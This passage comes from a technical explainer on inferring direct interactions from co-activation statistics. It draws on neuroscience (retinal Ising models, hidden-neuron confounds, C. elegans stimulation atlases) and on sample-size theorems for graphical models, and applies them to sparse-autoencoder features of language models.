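Some couplings also differed from the corresponding correlations because of a third cell. In one group, cells A and B had a correlation of 0.11 but a coupling of only −0.02, because both were strongly coupled to a third cell (0.52 and 0.70). In another group, two cells had a coupling of 0.13 but almost no correlation, because the third cell was positively coupled to one and negatively coupled to the other, which offset the effect of their direct coupling.

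These results do not show that the couplings are synapses. The cells were close enough to respond to overlapping parts of the scene, so a bright edge could make two of them fire together even if they were not connected. The model has no variable for the movie or for the retinal cells that send input to the ganglion cells, so it can represent their influence only as couplings. Schneidman and colleagues state that the model makes no assumptions about mechanism.

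They checked whether the movie alone could explain the correlations by fitting a model in which each cell responded to the movie independently, with its own firing rate at every moment. This model captured less of the structure than the Ising model in 232 of 250 groups, even though it had about 10,000 parameters and the Ising model had 55. The movie therefore doesn't fully explain the correlations, but shared noise from cells earlier in the retina could still account for some of the couplings.

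### Why small groups are easy to fit

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008) argue in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems* that the good fit was almost guaranteed. Let $\bar r$ be the average probability that a cell is on in a given bin, and $\Delta_N$ the fraction of the correlation structure that the pairwise model misses in a group of $N$ cells. When $N\bar r$ is much smaller than 1,

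$$\Delta_N\approx c\,(N-2)\,\bar r,$$

where $c$ depends on the correlations among pairs and triples but not on $N$.

In a small group of rarely active cells, almost every bin has zero, one or two cells active. The pairwise model accounts for those patterns by matching the single and pairwise rates, and it goes wrong only when three or more cells are active, which hardly ever happens. It therefore fits well whatever the circuit is like, and researchers can't infer anything about larger groups from the quality of the fit. For that, they need groups much larger than $1/\bar r$. Schneidman and colleagues had $N\bar r\approx0.35$ with ten cells, which puts the crossover, $1/\bar r$, at about 29 cells. Two other studies that Roudi and colleagues examined had values of $N\bar r$ between 0.06 and 0.4.

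Narrower time bins reduce $\bar r$ and so automatically improve the fit. But they also make neighbouring bins more dependent on each other, which the model does not include.

The objection applies to the couplings as well as to the fit. When $N\bar r$ is small, the coupling in the 0/1 coding is approximately

$$\theta_{ij}\approx\ln\frac{r_{ij}}{r_i\,r_j},$$

the logarithm of how much more often the two cells fire together than they would by chance. This depends on no other cell, so the fit has not separated direct from indirect dependence at all. Roudi and colleagues recommend plotting the fitted couplings against this formula. If the points fall on the line, the model adds very little to the correlations.

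The retinal couplings seem to have added information. If cells A and B fired at no more than 4.5 spikes per second, the highest rate in the recording, the formula implies a coupling of at least 0.19 in the plus-or-minus-one coding, but the fitted value was −0.02. The formula is an approximation that assumes correlations are not too strong relative to firing rates, and it was inaccurate for this pair.

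For SAE features, $N\bar r$ is the average number of the chosen features that are on at once. If 50 of 32,768 features are on for a typical token, a random set of 100 has $N\bar r\approx0.15$. An Ising model would probably fit such a set well, but the good fit would not be evidence that the model had found the network's interactions.

Huang (2016), in *Theory of population coupling and applications to describe high order correlations*, used data from a later and larger recording of 160 salamander ganglion cells. In a group of 40, an Ising model did not predict correlations among three cells well. A model with the same number of parameters, which related each pair's joint firing to the activity of the whole group, predicted 64% of these correlations to within a small tolerance. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* finds that pairwise models also approximate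 random networks surprisingly well when the interactions are strong, which is the opposite of the reason Roudi and colleagues gave for a good fit.

### How a hidden neuron creates couplings

For Gaussian variables, we can calculate exactly what happens when some neurons are missing. Let $x$ be the activity of the observed neurons and $h$ that of the hidden ones, with means of zero. Divide the full precision matrix into a block $K_O$ for the observed neurons, a block $K_H$ for the hidden ones and a block $K_{OH}$ that links the two, with transpose $K_{HO}$. The exponent of the joint density is

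$$-\tfrac12\big(x^\top K_O x+2x^\top K_{OH}h+h^\top K_H h\big).$$

Completing the square in $h$ turns this into

$$-\tfrac12\big(h+K_H^{-1}K_{HO}x\big)^\top K_H\big(h+K_H^{-1}K_{HO}x\big)-\tfrac12\,x^\top\big(K_O-K_{OH}K_H^{-1}K_{HO}\big)x.$$

To get the distribution of $x$ alone, integrate over $h$. The first term contributes only a constant, because $x$ just shifts the centre of a Gaussian without changing its area. The precision matrix of the observed neurons is therefore

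$$\tilde K_O=K_O-K_{OH}K_H^{-1}K_{HO}.$$

$K_O$ contains the couplings we want, with the hidden neurons held fixed. The subtracted matrix is the error from leaving the hidden neurons out. Its rank is at most the number of hidden neurons, but it can have nonzero entries everywhere.

Suppose one hidden neuron with variance 1 drives $p$ observed neurons that are not connected to each other. Each observed neuron's activity equals the hidden neuron's activity plus independent noise of variance 1. Then $K_O$ is the identity matrix, every entry of $K_{OH}$ is −1, and $K_H=1+p$. Every entry of the subtracted matrix is $1/(p+1)$, which gives each pair of observed neurons a partial correlation of $1/p$, compared with an ordinary correlation of 0.5.

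If we record only two of the driven neurons, their partial correlation is also 0.5, and the false link looks just like a real one. If we record 100, it falls to 0.01, because the hidden neuron's activity can be estimated almost exactly from the other 98. Recording more of the driven neurons weakens each false link, but there are now 4,950 of them, and with a million independent observations every one would be statistically significant.

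A network inferred from incomplete recordings may still look realistic. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025), a maximum-entropy model gave weights that resembled synapses: they were sparse, directed and balanced between excitation and inhibition, and a few were very strong. According to the paper, the weights may still reflect unobserved neurons or chemical signals outside synapses. Removing most of a neuron's inputs from the model also hardly changed the predictions for that neuron. The inputs must therefore carry much the same information, so accurate predictions are weak evidence that any particular input is a real connection.

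### Separating hidden causes from direct links

Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2010), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, take advantage of the different shapes of the two matrices. If each observed variable has few direct links, $K_O$ is sparse. If there are few hidden variables, the subtracted matrix has low rank. They estimate both at once by minimising

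$$-\log\det(S-L)+\mathrm{tr}\big((S-L)\hat\Sigma\big)+\lambda\big(\gamma\|S\|_1+\mathrm{tr}\,L\big),$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the sample covariance matrix, $S$ estimates the direct couplings and $L$ the effect of the hidden variables. $S-L$ must be a valid precision matrix, and $L$ cannot have negative eigenvalues. The first two terms and the penalty on $S$ work as in the graphical lasso. The trace of $L$ is the sum of its eigenvalues, so penalising it sets many eigenvalues to zero and keeps the rank low. The problem is convex, and the number of hidden variables does not have to be known in advance.

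The decomposition is unique only under two conditions. First, no observed variable can have too many direct links, because a densely connected group looks like the effect of a hidden variable. Second, each hidden variable must affect many observed ones, because if it affects only two, its effect looks like a direct link between them.

These conditions trade off against each other. With $r$ hidden variables whose effects are spread as evenly as possible over $p$ observed ones, and at most $d$ direct links per variable, the basic requirement is roughly

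$$d\sqrt{r/p}<\tfrac12.$$

With 10,000 observed and 25 hidden variables, this allows just under ten links per variable. The full theorem has stricter conditions. When they hold, the method recovers with high probability the correct links, their signs and the number of hidden variables. It cannot identify the hidden variables themselves, because many sets of them produce the same $L$.

In a language model, the method looks best suited to unmeasured causes that affect many features at once, such as a document's topic. An unmeasured component that acts on only two features would still produce a false link. A measured component that acts on hundreds of others violates the first condition, and the method could wrongly attribute its real links to a hidden variable.

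Models that include hidden variables can still misestimate coupling. Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, model each neuron's activity as a sum of influences from the stimulus, the other recorded neurons and a few hidden variables. Different combinations of these influences can fit the data equally well. In their simulations, standard methods systematically overestimated coupling and underestimated the response to the stimulus. Neither hidden variables nor a sparsity penalty alone fixed this. The error went away when they first determined accurately which coefficients were zero and then estimated the rest.

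The simulations show that estimation error alone can make neurons seem to respond much less to a stimulus once a model includes their neighbours. Many had taken an earlier finding of this effect to mean that other neurons are the main influence on a neuron. Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that common methods usually overestimate coupling in recordings from visual cortex, auditory cortex and the hippocampus. Nobody knows the true couplings in those recordings, so this conclusion depends on their improved estimates being right.

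A different remedy is to change which neurons are recorded during the experiment. *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data* simulated 50 neurons for 5.5 hours and used the activity of only two at each time step. The estimated connection weights had a correlation of 0.84 with the true ones, and only four of the 448 nonzero weights had the wrong sign. This works because every pair of neurons is eventually recorded together, so it does not help with a neuron that is never recorded.

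### Errors when every neuron is recorded

Das and Fiete (2020) tested whether inference would succeed if every neuron were observed. They simulated a ring of neurons, each with the same pattern of connections to the others, and scaled the strength of all the connections by a single number. They then tried to recover the connections from the neurons' activity.

According to Medical Xpress' report *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), a wide range of inference methods made the same error when connections were strong. They inferred connections between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected. Even sophisticated methods did this, and even with unlimited data from every neuron.

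The Fiete Lab's summary, *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020), attributes the errors to a mismatch between the statistical model and the way the network really works. A simple example shows why the same mismatch does more harm when connections are strong. Suppose B drives A and C through the same curved function, and a straight line in B captures 95% of that function's variance. A linear model that holds B fixed leaves the other 5% in both A and C, where it looks like a direct link. If the function has variance 1, the strength of the connection is $w$, and A and C each have independent noise of variance 1, their partial correlation is

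$$\frac{0.05\,w^2}{1+0.05\,w^2}.$$

This is 0.012 at $w=0.5$, which would be easy to ignore, but 0.56 at $w=5$. More data would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Stronger feedback also makes longer chains of synapses contribute to the correlation between two neurons, as *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* explains. A three-step path passes on 0.8% of a signal if each step passes on 20%, and 73% if each step passes on 90%. With strong feedback, the statistical model therefore has to account for far more indirect correlation, and small errors in doing so look like connections.

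In other simulations, the method from *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) recovered the connections of a weakly coupled network but failed when a few "command" neurons strongly drove the rest. Even its estimates of the weak connections were then wrong. The neurons fired together so often that the data varied too little to tell their effects apart.

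Conditioning on other neurons can still help in a synchronous network. *Inferring effective networks of spiking neurons* (2025) tested a method based on transfer entropy, which measures how much one neuron's past improves the prediction of another's future. When all the neurons fire close together in time, an inhibitory neuron can correlate positively with a neuron it suppresses. Its inhibitory effect appears only when the analysis conditions on the target's excitatory inputs. As synchrony rose, the method missed more inhibitory connections, but most of the connections it reported were still real. The harm from strong correlation therefore depends on the method and the network.

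As a remedy, Das and Fiete propose disturbing the network with a brief suppressive input, which does not have to target individual neurons. This pushes the activity far from its usual state, and for a short time afterwards it depends less on the patterns that feedback normally maintains. They found that simple correlations from this period could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity.

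### What time order adds

The couplings in an ordinary Ising model are symmetric because they describe which neurons are active at the same time. *Ising Models for Inferring Network Structure From Spike Data* (2011) argues that even a perfect fit to such data is unsatisfying if the parameters have no clear relation to the network's connections. Models that use time order come closer to describing these connections, since they predict each neuron's activity from what happened earlier.

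In the kinetic Ising model, the probability that neuron $i$ is on at the next time step is

$$P\big(s_i(t+1)=+1\mid s(t)\big)=\frac{e^{H_i(t)}}{e^{H_i(t)}+e^{-H_i(t)}},\qquad H_i(t)=h_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}s_j(t).$$

Here $J_{ij}$ is the effect of $j$ on $i$, which can differ from the effect of $i$ on $j$. The model can therefore distinguish the chain $A \to B \to C$ from the common cause $A \leftarrow B \to C$, even though both can produce the same table of simultaneous activity. In the chain, $A$'s present state helps predict $B$'s next state, whereas with the common cause $B$'s present state helps predict $A$'s next state.

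Donner and Opper (2017), in *Inverse Ising problem in continuous time*, developed an inverse Ising method without fixed time steps. They applied it to a simulated network of more realistic spiking neurons and found that the inferred couplings were related to the underlying synapses, even though the network did not follow the Ising model's rules.

Neuroscientists often use generalized linear models instead. A typical one gives neuron $i$ the firing rate

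$$\lambda_i(t)=\exp\Big(b_i+k_i^\top u(t)+\sum_j\sum_{\tau\ge1}w_{ij}(\tau)\,n_j(t-\tau)\Big),$$

where $b_i$ sets the baseline, $u(t)$ is the stimulus, $k_i$ is the neuron's response to it, and $n_j(t-\tau)$ is the number of spikes that neuron $j$ fired $\tau$ steps ago. The weights $w_{ij}(\tau)$ describe how the effect of a spike develops over time. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* fitted a model of this class to 1,000 simulated neurons and misclassified fewer than 1% of the possible connections under ideal conditions. With about a million possible connections, that could still mean several thousand errors.

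Time order does not solve the problem of hidden causes. If a hidden neuron reaches A after one step and C after two, A's activity will predict C's, and the model will report a connection from A to C. The same thing happens if the model looks back too short a time. Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, illustrate this with a single variable that depends on its last two values,

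$$x_{t+1}=a_1x_t+a_2x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t.$$

With $a_1=0.3$ and $a_2=0.4$, a regression on $x_t$ alone gives a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.3, because $x_t$ also stands in for $x_{t-1}$. In slow recordings, a signal can also pass from one neuron to the next within a single frame, so the two neurons appear active simultaneously and the data do not show which was active first.

### Comparisons with known wiring

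Simulations are useful here because the true connections are known. In a connectomics challenge, competitors tried to recover the wiring of simulated networks from calcium signals, which rise when neurons fire. The winning team first processed the signals to bring out the spikes, then took a weighted average of several partial correlation estimates. Partial correlations are symmetric, so the team needed a separate step to predict the direction of each connection. Their approach beat more elaborate methods with a simple measure of direct dependence, although careful processing of the recordings clearly mattered too.

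A few real circuits are also small enough and well enough understood to test inference methods. *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity* used spikes alone to recover the wiring of the pyloric circuit, which controls rhythmic stomach movements in crustaceans. A linear model of the neurons' firing rates did not recover it, so success depended on the choice of statistical model.

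Larger tests use the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Researchers have mapped its synapses with electron microscopes, but a synapse map leaves out the sign and strength of many connections and any signals that travel outside synapses. An inferred link can therefore be real even if the map has no connection there.

### Comparisons with stimulation

The closest biological equivalent of activation patching is to stimulate one neuron and watch the others. Optogenetics makes this possible by giving neurons a light-sensitive protein, so that a pulse of light activates them. One name for this kind of experiment is influence mapping. Neuroscientists did it in parts of the mouse cortex before anyone did it for most of the neurons in a worm's head.

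In *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022), Randi, Sharma and colleagues stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds in 113 worms while recording the others. They measured 23,427 ordered pairs, about two thirds of those in the head, and found a reliable response in at least 1,314, or 6%. They used a separate test to identify pairs with no meaningful response. Most pairs passed neither test, so a pair missing from the list of 1,314 may still have a connection.

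The measured effects agreed poorly with the wiring. Randi and colleagues simulated how signals should spread through the known synapses, and the predictions for individual pairs were worse than guessing the average response. Fitting the strengths and signs of the synapses to the measurements improved the agreement, but it remained poor. This is partly because neurons also release signalling molecules outside synapses. In mutant worms that largely lack this release, 53 of the 1,314 connections reliably disappeared, and the remaining effects agreed somewhat better with the wiring.

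The atlas explained ordinary activity better than the wiring did. Randi and colleagues recorded unstimulated worms and compared the correlations between neurons with three sets of predictions. Synapse counts matched the correlations worst, simulations based on the wiring matched them somewhat better, and simulations based on the measured responses matched them best, especially when only six neurons drove the rest.

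This does not mean that the correlations reveal direct connections. A response in the atlas can travel by any route, and the shortest path through the wiring between responding pairs averaged 2.1 synapses. Correlations reflect every route too. In a linear network, one could calculate the direct effects from the total effects. If $W$ contains the direct effects and $T$ the total effects once activity settles,

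$$T=W+W^2+W^3+\dots,\qquad W=I-(I+T)^{-1}.$$

The matrix inversion amplifies noise, however, and Randi and colleagues think it may need cleaner measurements than theirs.

Kinger and colleagues tested several statistical methods against both the synapse map and the atlas. They used four-minute recordings from 21 other worms, taken at four frames per second. After merging matching left and right neurons, they had 80 neurons per recording. The table shows the probability that each method scores a real link higher than an absent one, where guessing gives 0.5.

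| Method | Synapse map | Stimulation atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Kinger and colleagues' method | 0.581 | 0.637 |
| Ordinary correlation | 0.576 | 0.596 |
| Correlation with a time lag | 0.568 | 0.571 |
| Granger causality | 0.548 | 0.602 |
| Graphical lasso | 0.516 | 0.533 |

The graphical lasso, the only standard method here that estimates a sparse precision matrix, did worst on both tests and was barely better than guessing. Trying to remove indirect dependence gave worse results than leaving it in. Hidden neurons and slow calcium signals may have contributed to this, and near-duplicate neurons can also make real partial correlations very small.

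Kinger and colleagues' method extends the precision matrix to nonlinear dynamics. They train a neural network to estimate the score, the direction in which a short window of activity becomes more probable. They then multiply the part of the score for one neuron's past by the part for another's future and average the product over the recording. For Gaussian data, this average is exactly the corresponding entry of the precision matrix. For nonlinear dynamics with added Gaussian noise, the average is the mean effect of the first neuron on the second, scaled by the noise and with the sign reversed. When some neurons are hidden, the estimate also contains a bias that depends on how uncertain their activity is given the recorded neurons.

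The method's advantage over ordinary correlation was tiny for the presence of synapses but larger for their strength. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the connection weights in the synapse map, compared with 0.11 for ordinary correlation. As biologists would expect, the inferred links matched the synapse map best at short lags and most networks of slower chemical signals best at longer lags. On simulated networks of 20 neurons, the method scored 0.83 on the same scale as the table, while the competing methods scored between 0.48 and 0.60. It scored much lower on real worms, which shows that success in a simulation guarantees little when neurons are missing and the true dynamics are unknown.

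## How much data the estimates need

The amount of text needed depends only weakly on the number of components and far more on how many links each component has, how strong the couplings are and how often the components are active. Unlike neuroscientists, who rarely get to choose how much activity they record, anyone with a language model can collect more data by running more text through it.

### What the theorems require

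Let $p$ be the number of variables, $d$ the largest number of neighbours any variable has, and $n$ the number of samples. Most of the theorems concern finding every link without adding a false one, and all assume independent samples.

For Gaussian variables, let $\theta$ be the size of the smallest nonzero off-diagonal entry in the precision matrix. Ravikumar, Wainwright and colleagues (2008), in *High-dimensional covariance estimation by minimizing ℓ1-penalized log-determinant divergence*, prove that the graphical lasso finds the right links with high probability if $n$ is at least a constant times

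$$\Big(d^2+\frac1{\theta^2}\Big)\log p.$$

Neighbourhood selection needs only on the order of $(d+1/\theta^2)\log p$ samples, although the $d^2$ term in the graphical lasso's bound may come from the proof rather than the method. The constants in these bounds depend on the covariance matrix and can be large.

The factor $\log p$ comes from the number of covariances that have to be accurate at once. The chance that one sample covariance is off by more than $\delta$ falls exponentially, roughly as $e^{-cn\delta^2}$, and there are about $p^2$ covariances. All of them are accurate with high probability once $n$ exceeds about $2\log p/(c\delta^2)$. Doubling the number of components from 32,768 raises $\log p$ by only 7%. The penalty formula of Meinshausen and Bühlmann also depends only weakly on $p$, giving the same cut-off for 600 observations of 1,000 variables as for 875 observations of 32,768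 variables.

*High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression* (Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty, 2010) analyses a method that fits one lasso-penalised logistic regression per component of an Ising model. Suppose there are $p$ components, each with at most $d$ neighbours. If the number of samples $n$ exceeds $Ld^3\log p$ for some constant $L$, then with high probability the method adds no false links and finds every coupling larger than a constant times $\sqrt{d\log p/n}$. Doubling the number of neighbours multiplies the required number of samples by eight. If the theorem's conditions hold in the sample itself, $d^2$ can replace $d^3$, but even with the most favourable constants the proof requires more than $10{,}000\,d^2\log p$ samples, or about ten million for 32,768 components with ten neighbours each. Fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the theorem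 doesn't guarantee this.

Santhanam and Wainwright (2009) show in *Information-theoretic limits of selecting binary graphical models in high dimensions* that, in the worst case, any method needs at least a constant times $\max(d^2,1/\theta^2)\log p$ samples to find the right graph more than half the time, where $\theta$ is now the weakest coupling. Penalised logistic regression therefore needs at most about $d$ times as many samples as the best possible method, provided that its extra conditions hold and no coupling is much weaker than $1/d$.

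Learning the whole distribution takes far more data than finding the links. According to Daskalakis, Kandiros and Yao (2025, *Estimating Ising Models in Total Variation Distance*), estimating the probability of every possible event to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $p^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples for $p$ components, ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove that pseudolikelihood achieves this rate for some classes of weakly coupled models. For 32,768 components and an error of 0.1, that is about 100 billion samples. A model can therefore have the correct graph and still predict joint activity poorly.

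### Strong couplings hide links

Stronger couplings are easier to find up to a point, but very strong ones make the graph harder to recover. Santhanam and Wainwright show why with three components. Two of the three pairs have a coupling of $\theta$, the third has none, and the task is to find which pair is unlinked. A sample in which all three components match is equally likely under all three possible graphs, so it provides no information. Only samples in which one component differs from the others help. These make up 22% of samples when $\theta=1$, about one in 200 when $\theta=3$, and one in 11,000 when $\theta=5$.

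The same thing happens in larger groups, even if each coupling is moderate. In a group of components that are all linked to each other, two components will almost always match whether or not they have a link of their own. Let $\omega$ be the largest total coupling strength around any component. Every method fails at least half the time on some graph if $n$ is below

$$\frac{e^{\omega/4}\,d\,\theta\,\log(pd/4-1)}{128\,e^{3\theta/2}}.$$

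With 32,768 components and all couplings equal to 1, this limit is about 20,000 samples for 40 neighbours and 900 million for 80. The limit grows exponentially with the number of neighbours, $d$, unless the couplings shrink in proportion to $1/d$. But a coupling of size $1/d$ takes about $d^2$ samples to detect, which is why the general lower bound contains $d^2$.

### Incoherence

The lasso theorems also assume incoherence, the condition that the chain from A to B to C violated for the graphical lasso.

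For neighbourhood selection, the condition applies to every component $b$ that is not a neighbour of a given component $a$. When $b$ is regressed on the neighbours of $a$, and the sign of the coefficient is flipped for each neighbour that has a negative effect on $a$, the coefficients must sum to a value between −1 and 1. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that if the sum lies outside this range for any such $b$, the probability of avoiding false neighbours falls to zero as the sample grows.

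For example, let A be the sum of two independent components, B₁ and B₂, plus noise. Let C be 0.6 B₁ + 0.6 B₂ plus separate noise, with B₁, B₂ and C all having variance 1. A and C are independent given B₁ and B₂, so they should have no link. But C's coefficients on B₁ and B₂ sum to 1.2. Predicting A with 0.6 of each B therefore adds 1.2 units of penalty, while a coefficient of 1 on C adds only one unit and gives almost the same prediction. As a result, the lasso gives C a nonzero coefficient at every small penalty weight, even with unlimited data.

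The condition fails more easily for hubs. If A is the sum of 100 independent components and C has a coefficient of 0.02 on each of them, the coefficients sum to 2, even though the components together explain only 4% of C's variance.

The condition for Ising models has the same form, but weights each sample by how uncertain the component's state is given the others. Bento and Montanari (2009) prove in *Which graphical models are difficult to learn?* that lasso-penalised logistic regression requires this condition. Once couplings exceed a constant divided by $d$, the method fails on some graphs, including typical random graphs, no matter how many samples it gets. In simulations with 50 components, each with four neighbours, a small sample was enough when couplings were below about 0.42, but 10,000 samples were too few above that.

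Wu, Sanghavi and Dimakis (2018), in *Sparse Logistic Regression Learns All Discrete Pairwise Graphical Models*, prove that a version of the same regression recovers any Ising model without the incoherence condition. It also succeeded in tests on graphs that violate the condition. This seems to contradict Bento and Montanari's result, but the results differ mainly because the two papers use different rules for deciding which coefficients count as links. Bento and Montanari count every positive coefficient. Wu and colleagues, as in interaction screening, delete estimates smaller than half the weakest true coupling, which removes false links whose coefficients are small but not zero.

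The price is the amount of data. With $w$ as the largest sum of a component's couplings and field, ignoring signs, their guarantee needs about

$$\frac{w^2e^{12w}\log p}{\theta^4}$$

samples. Arenaza and colleagues replace incoherence with a different condition, that couplings are weak, and neither condition implies the other. Their theorem also assumes a starting estimate that already separates the real links from the rest. In their simulations the number of observations ranged from 32 to 4,096 for 256 variables, but all the data were Gaussian.

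### A worked case with rare features

An SAE with 32,768 features has 536,854,528 feature pairs. If 64 features are active on an average token, the mean firing rate is 1/512. Two independent features that fire at this rate will be active together once every 262,144 tokens on average.

With the usual 5% significance threshold, about 27 million independent pairs would pass by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of pairs. A pair then passes only if its result would occur by chance with probability below $9.3\times10^{-11}$, which keeps the chance of even one false detection under 5%.

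Chance co-firings approximately follow a Poisson distribution. In a million tokens, a pair needs at least 23 co-firings to pass the corrected threshold, about six times the 3.8 expected by chance. A million tokens is too few to detect exclusion in any pair, because even zero co-firings has a probability of $e^{-3.8}$, or 2.2%, by chance. About 12 million pairs would never fire together in that sample even if all the features were independent. For zero co-firings to pass the threshold, the expected number has to reach 23.1, which takes 6.1 million tokens.

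The table shows how many independent tokens give a 90% chance of detection, treating attraction and exclusion as separate searches.

| True co-firing rate | Independent tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 512 times chance (always on together) | 4,100 |
| 10 times chance | 0.65 million |
| Twice chance | 21 million |
| Half of chance | 49 million |
| Never on together | 6.1 million |

Detecting perfect exclusion between two features takes about 1,500 times as many tokens as detecting perfect attraction, because a pair's co-activation count can rise to many times its expected value but can't fall below zero. This ratio applies to dependence between two features considered alone. Estimating a coupling also requires separating that dependence from the effects of other features, which usually takes more data.

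Correcting for so many tests takes less additional data than one might expect. Without the correction, establishing perfect exclusion would still take about 0.8 million tokens. If the number of features doubled and the firing rate stayed the same, the corrected requirement would rise by 6%. But if the larger SAE still had 64 features active per token, each feature would fire half as often and chance co-firings would be a quarter as frequent, raising the requirement to about 26 million tokens. Some features are much rarer than average. For two features that each fire once per 100,000 tokens, establishing perfect exclusion would take 231 billion tokens.

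A researcher who can tolerate some false links can control the false discovery rate instead, for example by allowing 5% of the reported links to be false. If each feature truly excluded ten others, this would cut the number of tokens needed to detect perfect exclusion from 6.1 million to about 2.9 million, but co-firing would still be just as rare.

Rare firing also weakens the general theorems. The logistic regression theorem from 2010 uses an Ising model without fields, in which every component is on half the time. The guarantee of Wu and colleagues allows fields but includes them in $w$. An isolated feature with a firing rate of 1/512 has a field of about −3.1 in the plus-or-minus-one coding, which makes $e^{12w}$ about $10^{16}$ before counting any couplings. The table shows that some links need far less data than this guarantee requires.

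The graphical lasso's bound for variables with thin tails contains a constant about 1,100 times larger for an on-off feature at this rate than for one that is on half the time. How strongly a feature activates can also increase the sample needed. If the activations have heavy tails, Ravikumar and colleagues can guarantee success only with a sample that grows as a power of $p$ instead of its logarithm.

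Abbara and colleagues give a much lower figure for pseudolikelihood without a penalty. In very large, sparse networks without fields or short loops, real and absent links become perfectly separable once there are more than twice as many samples as components. For 32,768 components, the threshold is 65,536 samples. But in 65,536 tokens, a feature that fires at the average rate is on only 128 times, and two independent features that fire at that rate are expected to co-fire 0.25 times. The result assumes components that are on as often as off, so it can't be carried over to SAE features.

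### How many independent samples a text contains

Because neighbouring tokens are not independent, a text contains fewer independent samples than tokens. If every document has $m$ tokens, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two tokens of the same document in the quantity being measured. For a co-firing rate, this quantity is whether both features are on. Its correlation differs from pair to pair, so the same text has a different effective size for each pair.

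Even a correlation as small as $\rho=0.01$ makes ten million tokens, in documents of 1,000 tokens, equivalent to only about 910,000 independent tokens. The true error bars are therefore 3.3 times wider than those calculated by treating the tokens as independent. Longer documents hardly help, because with this correlation a document of any length is equivalent to at most 100 independent tokens.

When Decelle and Zhang simulated networks that change over time, they used ten runs of 500 steps from different random starting points instead of one run of 5,000, because a single run can get stuck in one region of possible states. If a system moves freely among its states, the choice should make no difference. For language models, many short documents from different sources are likewise usually better than a few books.

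Duplicated text is a bigger problem than neighbouring tokens. If every document appears twice, the number of tokens doubles without adding any information. Licences, web-page footers and other shared templates have the same effect on a smaller scale. A footer that activates both features once would need to appear on only 23 pages to pass the million-token test above. Researchers can remove duplicates or give near copies less weight, as protein scientists do with related sequences.

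### Resampling whole documents

Resampling documents shows how much the dependence within them affects the estimate for a given pair. The researcher draws documents at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of these estimates is the error bar.

If two components fire together 40 times in 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, resampling single tokens gives a standard error of about 6.3 co-firings, however they are spread across documents. Resampling whole documents gives almost the same error, 6.2, if the 40 co-firings come from 40 different documents. The excess over the 3.8 expected by chance is then nearly six standard errors. But if two documents contain 20 each, resampling documents gives a standard error of 28, and the excess is only 1.3 standard errors. About 13% of the resamples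 contain neither document, so they have no co-firings.

Resampling doesn't work for pairs that never fire together, because every resample also gives zero and the error bar has no width. A rough correction is to multiply the number of tokens needed by the typical size of a cluster of chance co-firings. If they usually came in groups of five within a document, the 6.1 million tokens needed to establish perfect exclusion would become about 30 million. A thousand resamples also can't measure a probability of one in ten billion, so the corrected threshold still depends on an assumed distribution such as the Poisson.

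### What screening saves and loses

A researcher can save computation by first picking a short list of candidate neighbours for each feature and fitting couplings only to those. With 500 candidates per feature, each regression has about 65 times fewer variables.

Considering only components with a high enough correlation as candidate neighbours saves much more computation in methods that search through sets of neighbours. One such method tests whether each candidate still affects a component when others are held fixed. According to Bento and Montanari, its running time grows as $(2p)^{2d+1}$, which is about $5\times10^{33}$ for $p=32{,}768$ components with $d=3$ neighbours each. Restricting the candidates reduces this to roughly $p^2\log p$ for small $d$. Their guarantee requires couplings below a constant divided by $d$, so that correlation fades quickly with distance in the graph. With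 stronger couplings, distant components can correlate as much as neighbours do.

Screening saves little data. With 500 candidates for each feature, at most 16.4 million pairs remain, which lowers the corrected requirement for perfect exclusion by 15%. This saving is valid only if the researcher screens on one set of documents and tests on another, because pairs selected for looking dependent will look dependent again when tested on the same data.

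Screening can also discard real links. Ravikumar and colleagues discuss a Gaussian example with four variables, in which every pair except 1 and 4 is linked. If the linked pairs other than 2 and 3 each correlate at 0.5, the correlations are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.5&0.5\\0.5&1&0&0.5\\0.5&0&1&0.5\\0.5&0.5&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Variables 2 and 3 have a partial correlation of −0.5 but a correlation of zero, because their negative direct link exactly cancels the positive dependence that runs through 1 and 4. Variables 1 and 4 have a correlation of 0.5 but no direct link. Screening by correlation would therefore keep 1 and 4 and discard 2 and 3. Exact cancellation is a special case, but near cancellation can hide a link just as well, as with the two retinal cells that had a coupling of 0.13 and almost no correlation.

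Screening by correlation almost always discards pairs of rare features that exclude each other. Two features that each fire on 1 in 512 tokens and never fire together have a correlation of only −0.002, the most negative value possible at that rate, so any reasonable cut-off would remove them. One remedy is to screen by the ratio of observed to expected co-firings, and only where the expected number is large enough that zero co-firings would be unlikely by chance.

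### Stable links can still be wrong

A link that appears in every resample can still be false, because resampling measures how much an estimate varies between samples and cannot detect an error that all the samples share. In the example with A, B₁, B₂ and C, the lasso penalty produces a false link between A and C, and larger samples make that link appear more consistently. A hidden common cause that acts throughout the text also produces a false link in every set of documents.

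A clear gap between zero and nonzero couplings can be misleading too. Decelle and Zhang fitted one simulated data set with two lasso penalties, 0.1 and 1.1. Both fits seemed to separate real links cleanly from absent ones, but they gave different graphs.

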